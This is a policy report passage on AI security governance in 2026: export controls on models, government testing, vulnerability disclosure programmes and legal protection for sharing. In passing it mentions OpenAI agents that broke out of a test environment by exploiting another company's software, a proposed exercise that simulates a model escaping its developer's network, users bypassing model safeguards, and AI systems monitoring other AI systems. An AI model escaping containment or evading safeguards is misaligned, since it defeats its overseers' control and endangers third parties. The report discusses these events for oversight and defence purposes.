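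The US government can use export controls to force a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for customers worldwide. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, officials reportedly acted after Amazon told them how a user could bypass the safeguards. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the protections before the models returned. They also reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release in July.

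The left-leaning Center for American Progress says the result functions as a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has complained of "de facto" licensing. They have a point, because a developer that had just seen its competitor's models disappear would hesitate to turn down a request for early access. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

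Developers therefore face severe action at unpredictable times, and may face no consequences for smaller failings. A bank knows that it will probably face a repair plan first, then an outside review, then restrictions on its business. Developers and the government could agree on similar steps without a licence. The developer would write down what it will fix and by when, testers would try the same attack again, and the agency would tell the trusted partners if the problem remained. The secret framework may already include similar steps. If it does, publishing that part would help everyone.

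### Few testers and fast-moving models

A shortage of AI experts limits how much testing the government can do. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to hire more experts at CAISI and NIST, and to let national laboratories, universities and qualified private firms also test models. Developers and the auditors they choose now do almost all the testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

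Bank supervisors also had too few experts, so they relied on accreditation. An industry body, CREST, examines the specialists who lead CBEST tests, so the Bank of England needs only enough experts to choose good scenarios and recognise a poor report. The government could accredit AI testers in the same way. It would have to stop developers from rewarding lenient testers with more work, perhaps by assigning testers itself and collecting the fee from the developer. The Huawei arrangement had roughly this strength, since the company paid but could not control the conclusions.

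The speed of AI progress is harder to deal with. At AISI's February rate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(36/4.7), or about 200, during the three years between DORA tests. It would grow by about 16% during a 30-day review. A 30-day review can therefore still be useful, but a result from last year is weak evidence of what this year's models can do.

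AI testing needs to follow changes in the model rather than a fixed schedule. A developer could ask for a new test when it has trained a model much further, given it new tools or let it run for much longer on each task. The order's provision for models "under development" would allow this. Testers should also repeat some tests on released models, since AISI has found that people can get more out of the same model as they learn to use it. The least expensive of these tests are already largely automated, so a small agency could repeat them every month and have its experts focus on results that change sharply.

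### Attacking the developer

The American framework measures what a model can do to other people's networks, but does not test whether spies could steal the model or whether the model could escape the developer's own test network. CBEST would need almost no changes to test for both, because it already tests companies' defences.

In one scenario, officials who know how Chinese state hackers work would help write a plan for stealing a model's parameters. Hired attackers would carry it out without telling the developer's security staff. The test would show, before a real attack, whether anyone would notice an intruder as hard to detect as Salt Typhoon.

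In another scenario, the attackers would start inside the company's systems, playing a test model that has found a way onto the internet, and try to reach an outside computer that belongs to the testers. This exercise would have been realistic before the break-in at Hugging Face. The senators' letter cites revelations that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have occurred over several months without OpenAI's staff detecting them. The letter asks for security standards for the environments where companies train, test and use their models. Regular staged attacks would show whether a company met those standards.

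These tests would also be easier for developers to accept than most government scrutiny. The testers would not need to learn how the company trains its models, and many security firms already know how to do the work. The main risk is that the test report would show how to steal very valuable software. Banks run a similar risk with every CBEST report, and they limit it by showing the report to very few people.

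### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who can answer their questions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that his staff were at OpenAI by invitation. They could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements covered other parts of their work. He also warned that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because there are too many agents for people to watch.

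On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

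The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without explaining what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

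The public evidence does not show who is right. Companies have to protect some information, such as customers' data or the details of an unpatched flaw, even from evaluators they trust, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But whatever the three did, other employees now have a reason to say less when an evaluator asks an awkward question. If they do, METR and the auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord will learn less, and may not realise it.

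Bank tests reduce this risk by establishing in advance who may talk to the testers. Members of the control group know that briefing the testers and the supervisor is part of their job, and the supervisor can question them directly. An agreement with an AI evaluator could name the employees who will work with it, list the few subjects they may not discuss, and specify who decides in doubtful cases. It could also require the company to tell the evaluator whenever it removes one of those employees, and let the evaluator interview that person afterwards.

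## From a discovered vulnerability to an installed patch

Tests of how well an AI model can hack often uncover flaws in other people's software. Someone then has to check each flaw, report it to the right person, write a patch and install it on the machines that need it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software but knew of patches for only 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

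### One flaw in wolfSSL

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling a product's maker about a flaw and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. One example involves wolfSSL, a free software library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections and to check a website's certificate, the digital proof that the site is genuine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a mistake in the certificate check and built an exploit for it. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

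A model's finding is only a candidate until someone reproduces it. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to reproduce the findings, judge how serious each flaw is and write reports for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed about one in six of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem than the backlog of unreviewed candidates, but the model does tend to overrate how serious its findings are. Reviewers agreed with the rating for only 62.4% of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May.

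Analysts next check whether someone else has already reported the flaw. Five people can report the same flaw in a popular library in one week, each describing it differently. Analysts can search the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number (the wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194), but the list leaves out flaws that are still secret. Two AI developers can therefore report the same flaw without knowing about each other's reports. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the record. These hashes don't expose duplicates, because two different descriptions of the same flaw produce different hashes.

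The finder then has to tell the maker. A large company has a security team for this, whereas an open-source project may have one volunteer, or nobody. If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory do some of this work for CISA. The analysts check that the flaw is new, put the finder in touch with the maker, and ask the maker to confirm it, according to the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). The maintainers of a library like wolfSSL may not know which companies have built it into their products. Telling all of them in advance would also make a leak much more likely.

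Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet while the maintainers work on it. By convention, this embargo lasts until 90 days after discovery, or until about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic follows the convention, while OpenAI leaves its deadlines open by default. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* explains that complicated bugs may take longer to fix properly. A fixed deadline puts pressure on a slow company, while an open one gives volunteer maintainers more time. But the embargo protects users only until attackers find the flaw, so 90 days of secrecy will protect users less as attackers' models improve.

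Most reports now stall at the repair stage. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious bugs they had fixed by May, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own the code do much better because they employ engineers who can change it without asking anyone. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

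Once a patch is released, attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old code with the new. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, expects them to do this with AI. It therefore intends to judge its repair programme by how many patches people install, not how many it publishes, SecurityWeek reported. Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

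Getting the wolfSSL patch onto a device takes at least two more steps. The maker of a home router, for example, has to build the repaired library into its own software and send out an update, which the owner then has to install. If the maker has gone out of business, the router keeps the flaw. After attackers began exploiting Log4j in 2021, CISA and companies needed months to find and fix the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Anthropic's count of 629 covers flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

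### A flaw that every phone company knew about

The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, has run a disclosure scheme since 2017 for flaws that affect many companies, such as a mistake in a technical standard. Reports of flaws in a single maker's phone go to that maker. A panel of industry experts assesses each report the GSMA accepts, and the GSMA passes it to its members and to the bodies that write the standards.

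In 2021, for example, researchers reported through the scheme that GEA-1, an old cipher for mobile data, was so weak that the weakness looked deliberate. The standards had forbidden the cipher in new phones since 2013, but the researchers found it in several recent models. The industry then added a test to catch phones that still supported it. The scheme worked well in this case because a small number of phone makers could remove the cipher at little cost.

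It could do far less about Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which phone networks use to connect calls, deliver text messages and find customers who are travelling. Engineers designed SS7 in the 1970s for a small group of mostly state-owned telephone companies that trusted one another. A network that receives an SS7 request has no reliable way to check who sent it. Someone with access to the system can request a phone's location or redirect its messages.

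The German researcher Tobias Engel publicly showed in 2008 that he could locate phones using SS7. In 2014 he and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately showed how to listen to calls. In 2017 thieves in Germany used SS7 to intercept the codes that banks send by text message, and emptied customers' accounts. By then every large operator knew about the weakness, and the GSMA had written guidance on how to block suspicious requests. Yet in 2024 a CISA official, Kevin Briggs, told the FCC that people were still using SS7 and a newer system with similar weaknesses to track phones in the United States.

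No one could simply patch SS7, because networks have to accept requests from abroad for their customers to use their phones there. An operator can install a firewall that rejects suspicious requests, but this costs money and risks blocking real customers. Customers can't see whether their operator has installed one. Some operators also earned money by leasing out network addresses that other companies, including surveillance firms, used to send SS7 messages.

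In April 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, banned that leasing after concluding that the industry's own efforts had not stopped the abuse. This was more than sixteen years after Engel's first demonstration. Most flaws that AI finds are ordinary coding mistakes and much easier to repair than SS7. But some are in products whose makers have no more reason to pay to fix them than the phone companies had. Organising the list of flaws better won't change that.

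### Gold Eagle's mandate

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from scanning the same code twice, find and check flaws itself, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. On 14 July, six weeks after President Trump signed the order, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, had begun taking in and ranking flaws.

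The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead this work, since CISA had been coordinating disclosures for years. One likely reason is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. The law firm K&L Gates took the Treasury's public statements as a sign that financial firms would get attention first (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and sponsored by CISA. Finders, makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw there privately. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that finders can remain anonymous. Gold Eagle adds software that takes in large numbers of AI-found flaws, checks them, merges duplicates and ranks them by importance. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)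 then decide which flaws to take up with the makers.

The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that CISA wants people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly, and that a company under attack should still use the existing incident channels.

The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to report a flaw, stop scanning or install a patch. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, and the executive order required it to issue new directives, but a private hospital that gets a warning from Gold Eagle is free to ignore it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the government had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how the data would be protected. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse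 for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that officials were still building a way to send information about flaws to the people who needed it without leaks.

### The industry's own programmes

By the time Gold Eagle opened, AI developers and software companies had started several programmes of their own. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. In the first month, those organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and most of the figures it has published come from those scans.

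According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 23 weeks, it reported about 150 more flaws each week while maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone and Anthropic reports some findings that nobody has checked.

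The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few flaws had patches, and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has since named more of the affected projects as their embargoes ended, and the hashes let people check what it knew and when. It still can't publish the details of thousands of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so part of Schneier's objection will remain.

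OpenAI started Daybreak in May in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. In Patch the Planet, which is part of Daybreak, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find flaws and write fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes. By November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed totals of 65 projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers had accepted.

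Maintainers had accepted a patch for about 24% of the issues OpenAI found, while Anthropic knew of patches for 12% of the flaws it reported. These percentages are not directly comparable because the two companies count different things. Still, OpenAI's higher figure fits maintainers' experience that they can check a good patch much faster than they can write one. OpenAI also works with far fewer projects and pays experts to help each of them. It has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and others.

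Akrites deals with the confusion that several such programmes cause. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, JPMorgan Chase and others founded it in June, under the Linux Foundation. It has one disclosure process and one response team, so a maintainer can deal with a single partner who has already compared the reports. The Linux Foundation (2026) promises that Akrites will itself repair the latest version of important packages that have no active maintainer. This is probably its most useful promise, because reporting a vulnerability doesn't help if nobody is there to read the report.

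Chainguard, a software security company, runs another coalition, Athena. Its members submit flaws through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard merges duplicates and builds repaired versions of the software. Members can use these for 30 days before the flaw becomes public. Other partners, including the network companies Cloudflare and Akamai, get enough information to block attacks on customers who have not patched. Chainguard's *Athena* page gives the example of a rural water plant, which would get this protection without doing anything. Athena then hands its fixes to Akrites, except when a flaw affects only old versions.

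Athena's 30 days help big member banks such as JPMorgan Chase and BNY, but leave everyone else running software that a few dozen companies know to be faulty. The blocking partly makes up for this, but it doesn't protect machines whose traffic never passes through a partner's network. Chainguard also has a commercial interest because it sells the repaired software.

| Programme | Run by | Main job | Published results |
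|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Sort AI-found flaws and get them to makers | No totals at its launch |
| Glasswing and Anthropic's own scans | Anthropic | Find and report flaws | 5,087 open-source flaws reported, 629 patched |
| Daybreak's Patch the Planet | OpenAI and Trail of Bits | Find flaws and write patches | 1,885 issues, 458 patches accepted |
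| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinate disclosure, repair abandoned software | No totals at its launch |
| Athena | Chainguard | Pool members' findings, protect members early | 21,175 flaws that Chainguard calls validated |

### What Gold Eagle could add

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government had no need to step in because companies were already doing a great job. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*, so Stamos has a stake in the question. The companies' own figures also suggest that they are better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. His stronger point was that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He thought the government should rehire CISA's staff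 and rebuild the agency's relationships instead of starting again at the Treasury.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, was more hopeful. She thought that checking reports and merging duplicates before they reached maintainers would be valuable if the government did it well. She expected less from coordinating scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought a realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

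Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC could afford enough analysts to keep reports from waiting for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC. This should help with sorting, but analysts may still have to persuade a reluctant company that its product is faulty.

An attacker who broke into VINCE could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place", as Moussouris put it, instead of breaking into a thousand projects. Gold Eagle could lower this risk by keeping the exploit and the exact location of the flaw separate from the rest of the report, and by deleting both once the maker has them. The public documents do not say whether it does either.

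CISA answered some of the criticism in August by saying that Gold Eagle would supplement private programmes rather than replace them. It described the programme as "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, thought it could help local governments that can't find flaws on their own. Shane Barney, another former official, thought companies might still hesitate to report unpatched flaws until they knew what legal protection they would get.

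The government probably has most to offer near the end of the process. Its agencies know which flaws foreign hackers are using and which water companies run the affected equipment. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, said telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it was "a really important role for the government". If an operator can't patch its equipment, the advice might be to disconnect it from the internet.

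A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Cybersecurity Dive still could not tell how much value it would create. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to measure a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. The most useful measure would be the time from receiving a vulnerability report to having the patch installed on most affected machines.

### Five hundred reports in a week

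A simple example shows how much a clearinghouse can achieve by removing duplicate reports. Suppose a group of maintainers receives 500 reports in a week. Forty percent are duplicates, which leaves 300 different reports, and half of those describe real flaws, leaving 150 to fix. The group has 1,000 hours of staff time. Triaging a report, which means checking whether it is real and urgent, takes one hour, and fixing a flaw takes six.

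| | Duplicates left in | Duplicates removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to triage | 500 | 300 |
| Hours spent on triage | 500 | 300 |
| Hours left for repairs | 500 | 700 |
| Flaws fixed | 83 | 117 |
| Real flaws added to the backlog | 67 | 33 |

When someone else removes the duplicates, the maintainers fix about 40% more flaws, and the backlog still grows but half as fast. After ten weeks they would have about 330 unfixed flaws instead of about 670.

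They could stop the growth by finding another 200 hours a week, or by cutting the average repair from six hours to about four hours and 40 minutes. Programmes that send a tested patch with the report help shorten repairs. If Gold Eagle filtered out false reports as well as duplicates, triage would take 150 hours, and the group could fix about 142 flaws.

Filtering out false reports may matter less in future, because models are getting better at telling real flaws from false ones. Lorenc thought that worries about false reports were already a bit outdated. But a higher share of real reports makes the backlog worse. If 94% of the 300 reports were real, as in the batches that Anthropic's outside firms have checked, the maintainers would have 282 flaws to fix and still have time for only 117, so the backlog would grow by 165 a week.

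With a backlog like that, which flaws maintainers fix first matters more than how many they fix. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a hospital's systems should come before fifty that crash a desktop program. But attackers can also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and AI models are increasingly good at this, so maintainers can't safely ignore low-rated flaws forever.

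### Flaws that the government keeps

Companies that report flaws to the government are telling an organisation that also uses flaws to spy. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, whose fix protects all users, including foreign spies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds it.

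The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers or acquires a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. Their representatives weigh how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could provide. A review board, which includes the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the CIA, decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

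The charter allows exceptions, for example when an agency has bought a flaw under an agreement not to reveal it. The charter is a policy, not a law, so a president can change it. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not say how many it withheld.

Keeping a flaw secret led to serious harm in the case of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and on 12 May North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit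 more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

The victims had had 59 days to install the patch, so the NSA's secrecy was not the only cause. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected health organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given victims years to patch, but the agency would have lost what former officials described as an extraordinary source of intelligence. The public cannot judge how valuable that source was.

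The NSA has since disclosed some important flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a mistake in how Windows checked certificates, much like the later one in wolfSSL, and for the first time let the company credit it publicly. That was a good sign, but outsiders can see only the flaws the agency discloses.

Gold Eagle exposes AI developers more directly to this conflict. The Treasury had to consult the NSA when it formed the clearinghouse, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, helps manage it. The equities charter exempts flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure, which should cover most of what companies submit through VINCE. The executive order also requires Gold Eagle to run its own scans, and it is less clear what happens to the flaws they find. The NSA does not need to take flaws from the clearinghouse because it could run a capable model itself, but companies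 may still hesitate to submit flaws if they suspect that it might take them.

The volume is also far beyond what the equities process can handle. Through the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic alone reported about 43 flaws every two days, more than the government disclosed through the process in all of fiscal year 2023. A board that meets monthly can't debate thousands of flaws one by one, so agencies will need a default. The safest default is to tell the maker at once unless an agency can show why disclosure of that particular flaw should wait. Models also make secrecy less valuable, because a foreign government with a similar model may well find the same flaw within weeks.

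The government could reassure companies with a written rule that every flaw reported to Gold Eagle goes to the software's maker within a few days, and that no agency may use it against a target before then. The NSA could still advise on which flaws are most urgent, since it knows what foreign hackers are looking for. An inspector outside the agency should have access to the records of who looked at each report.

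### Compulsory reports in China and Europe

Since September 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules also restrict publishing details before a patch is ready, and forbid people to share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry reach organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

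The government's response to the Log4j flaw showed how seriously it took prompt reporting. A researcher at Alibaba's cloud company found the flaw in November 2021 and, in keeping with coordinated disclosure, told the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

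The Chinese rules also matter to American developers. If Anthropic or Gold Eagle privately reports a flaw to a company that sells the affected product in China, that company may have to pass the report on to the ministry within two days. Chinese intelligence could then learn of the flaw months before most users can patch it. A finder can't easily avoid this, because only the maker can fix the product. This is another reason to send a working patch with the report, to shorten the time between the report and the repair.

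The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires reports, but on far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are using it. They have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team can delay passing on details if spreading them would be dangerous.

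Dozens of security experts opposed an earlier draft in 2023, warning that governments would gain a store of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or misuse. Some of that risk remains in the final rule, since a flaw that one criminal gang is using may still be unknown to everyone else. But the rule does not cover the thousands of flaws that only a researcher or an AI developer knows about. From December 2027, the act will also require makers to repair flaws and provide security updates, which Gold Eagle cannot do. This duty lasts for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. It would give a router maker a legal reason to install the wolfSSL patch.

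If the United States ever makes reporting to Gold Eagle compulsory, the European limit, which requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already using, would be the better model. It would focus reporting on the flaws that are hurting people. A duty to report every flaw would produce a far more dangerous list and tens of thousands of reports that nobody has time to read.

An American version, however, would need to define exploitation more broadly. The European duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026, they used a flaw in another company's program, but no person had told them to attack anyone, so a lawyer could argue that the program's maker would have had no duty to report the flaw. It was just as dangerous to the program's other users,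 so an American duty should cover any unauthorised use, whether or not a person intended it.

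## Legal protection for firms that share

In FS-ISAC's early years, lawyers advised banks to keep quiet about cyberattacks. Companies that might report flaws to Gold Eagle now have similar doubts. Congress dealt with most of the banks' worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), but the act covers only some of what AI developers know, and it has lapsed twice since September 2025. It also does not protect a company that the government punishes after a dispute, as Anthropic says happened to it in 2026.

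### What a company risks by sharing

Customers may sue a developer for passing on their conversations, and victims of an incident may use the developer's account of it in court. Rivals left out of an information exchange may bring an antitrust claim and can collect three times their losses if they win. If the developer reports an incident to a federal agency, journalists or competitors may request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. A regulator may also open a case because of the report.

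Competitors can also learn valuable information from the report, such as how far a developer's next model has progressed. Legislators can reduce most of the legal risks of sharing, but they can do little about this commercial risk.

Economists have studied firms' choices about sharing since the first ISACs opened. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published a model in which firms that share can reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm then spends less on security, and does best by reading the others' reports while withholding its own. They concluded that an exchange needs an incentive for members to contribute. Kjell Hausken found in 2007 that firms share only when an attack on one also endangers the other.

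Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, sharing encourages firms to spend more on security, and it benefits them most when their products are close substitutes. Sharing would therefore benefit AI developers, but only if customers rewarded better security, and few customers can judge it. All of this work is theoretical, and outsiders rarely have the records needed to test it.

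### A rule for deciding

A company that cares only about its own interests should share if R > pL + C, where R is the expected return from sharing, p is the chance of a lawsuit, L is what the suit would cost and C is the competitive cost. The expected legal cost is pL.

Suppose a developer expects to gain $1 million from sharing, mostly from the warnings others give it in return. Sharing would also help its rivals, which would cost it $0.3 million, and a lawsuit would cost it $100 million. If legal protection cuts the chance of a lawsuit from 2% to 0.2%, sharing goes from an expected loss of $1.3 million to an expected gain of $0.5 million.

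| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Expected legal cost | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Competitive cost | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total cost | $2.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Net result | A loss of $1.3 million | A gain of $0.5 million |

The developer shares only if it has legal protection. With these invented figures, the decision changes at a 0.7% chance of a lawsuit. Nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately, so a cautious lawyer can usually justify advising the developer not to share.

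Legal protection does not change the developer's decision if the competitive cost of sharing is high enough. If that cost were $0.9 million, the total cost with protection would be $1.1 million, and the developer would still not share the warning. The competitive cost could easily be that high for a warning about an unreleased model, but it would be almost nothing for a warning about a criminal's internet addresses.

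The rule also leaves out the benefits to everyone else. If the warning would save hospitals $20 million, the developer has no financial reason to count that saving, but Congress has reason to. This is the main economic argument for protecting companies that share, and it also supports requiring reports when protection is not enough.

### The 2015 Act, clause by clause

The act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a vulnerability, a way around a security control, hostile scanning of a network, or the harm an incident has caused. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule for blocking certain traffic. The definition excludes measures that break into or seriously damage someone else's computer, so the act does not let victims hack their attackers.

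Companies may share both kinds of information with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, that phrase protects companies from lawsuits under wiretapping and communications privacy laws. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the bill, but recent inspectors' reviews have found no violations of this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

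The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving information in the ways it allows. To get this protection when sharing with the government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. CNAS (2026) describes the protection through that channel as stronger. Follow-up conversations and reports to a company's own regulator are exempt from this requirement, but a developer that reports a new threat directly to the NSA or CAISI may not be protected. The act also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the incident itself.

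**Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures and help each other deal with a threat. They may not use the exchange to fix prices, divide a market, or swap customer lists or plans for future competition.

Information that a company shares with the federal government under the act is exempt from disclosure under FOIA and state public records laws. Sharing it does not waive the company's trade secret protection or, as Inside Privacy notes, its legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

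Federal and state agencies may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, but they may use it when writing new rules on computer security. Police and prosecutors may use it for certain serious matters, including threats to life, fraud and espionage.

The government's main tool for sharing under the act is an automated service that passes indicators between computers. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of these indicators come from government agencies. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The law did not change in those years, so legal protection alone is evidently not enough to sustain a high volume of sharing.

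### Do the definitions fit AI?

Congress did not mention AI in the act, and courts have barely interpreted its definitions, so a cautious lawyer could dispute any row of this table.

| What a developer knows | Is it probably covered? | What the act probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How capable a model is | Mostly not | Test scores, forecasts and release plans |
| Which vulnerabilities it has found | Yes | Very little |
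| How customers misuse it | Largely | Misuse unrelated to hacking, unnecessary personal details |
| Which incidents it has caused | Partly | Ignored alarms and other failures of management |

The act covers vulnerabilities most clearly, because it names them, and a model's capabilities least clearly. It defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system, and an unreleased model on its developer's servers may not have taken any. If the model has found a new method of attack, the developer can share the method as an indicator, but probably can't share that the model now succeeds twice as often. A report on a future product could also count as a plan for future competition, which the antitrust clause excludes from protection.

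Misuse reports count as indicators under the act when a customer is attacking someone's computers. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts, because the act protects information about ways around a "security control", meaning something that protects a computer system or its data. A safeguard that stops a model from writing malware protects other people's systems, while one that stops it from explaining how to make a poison doesn't protect a computer.

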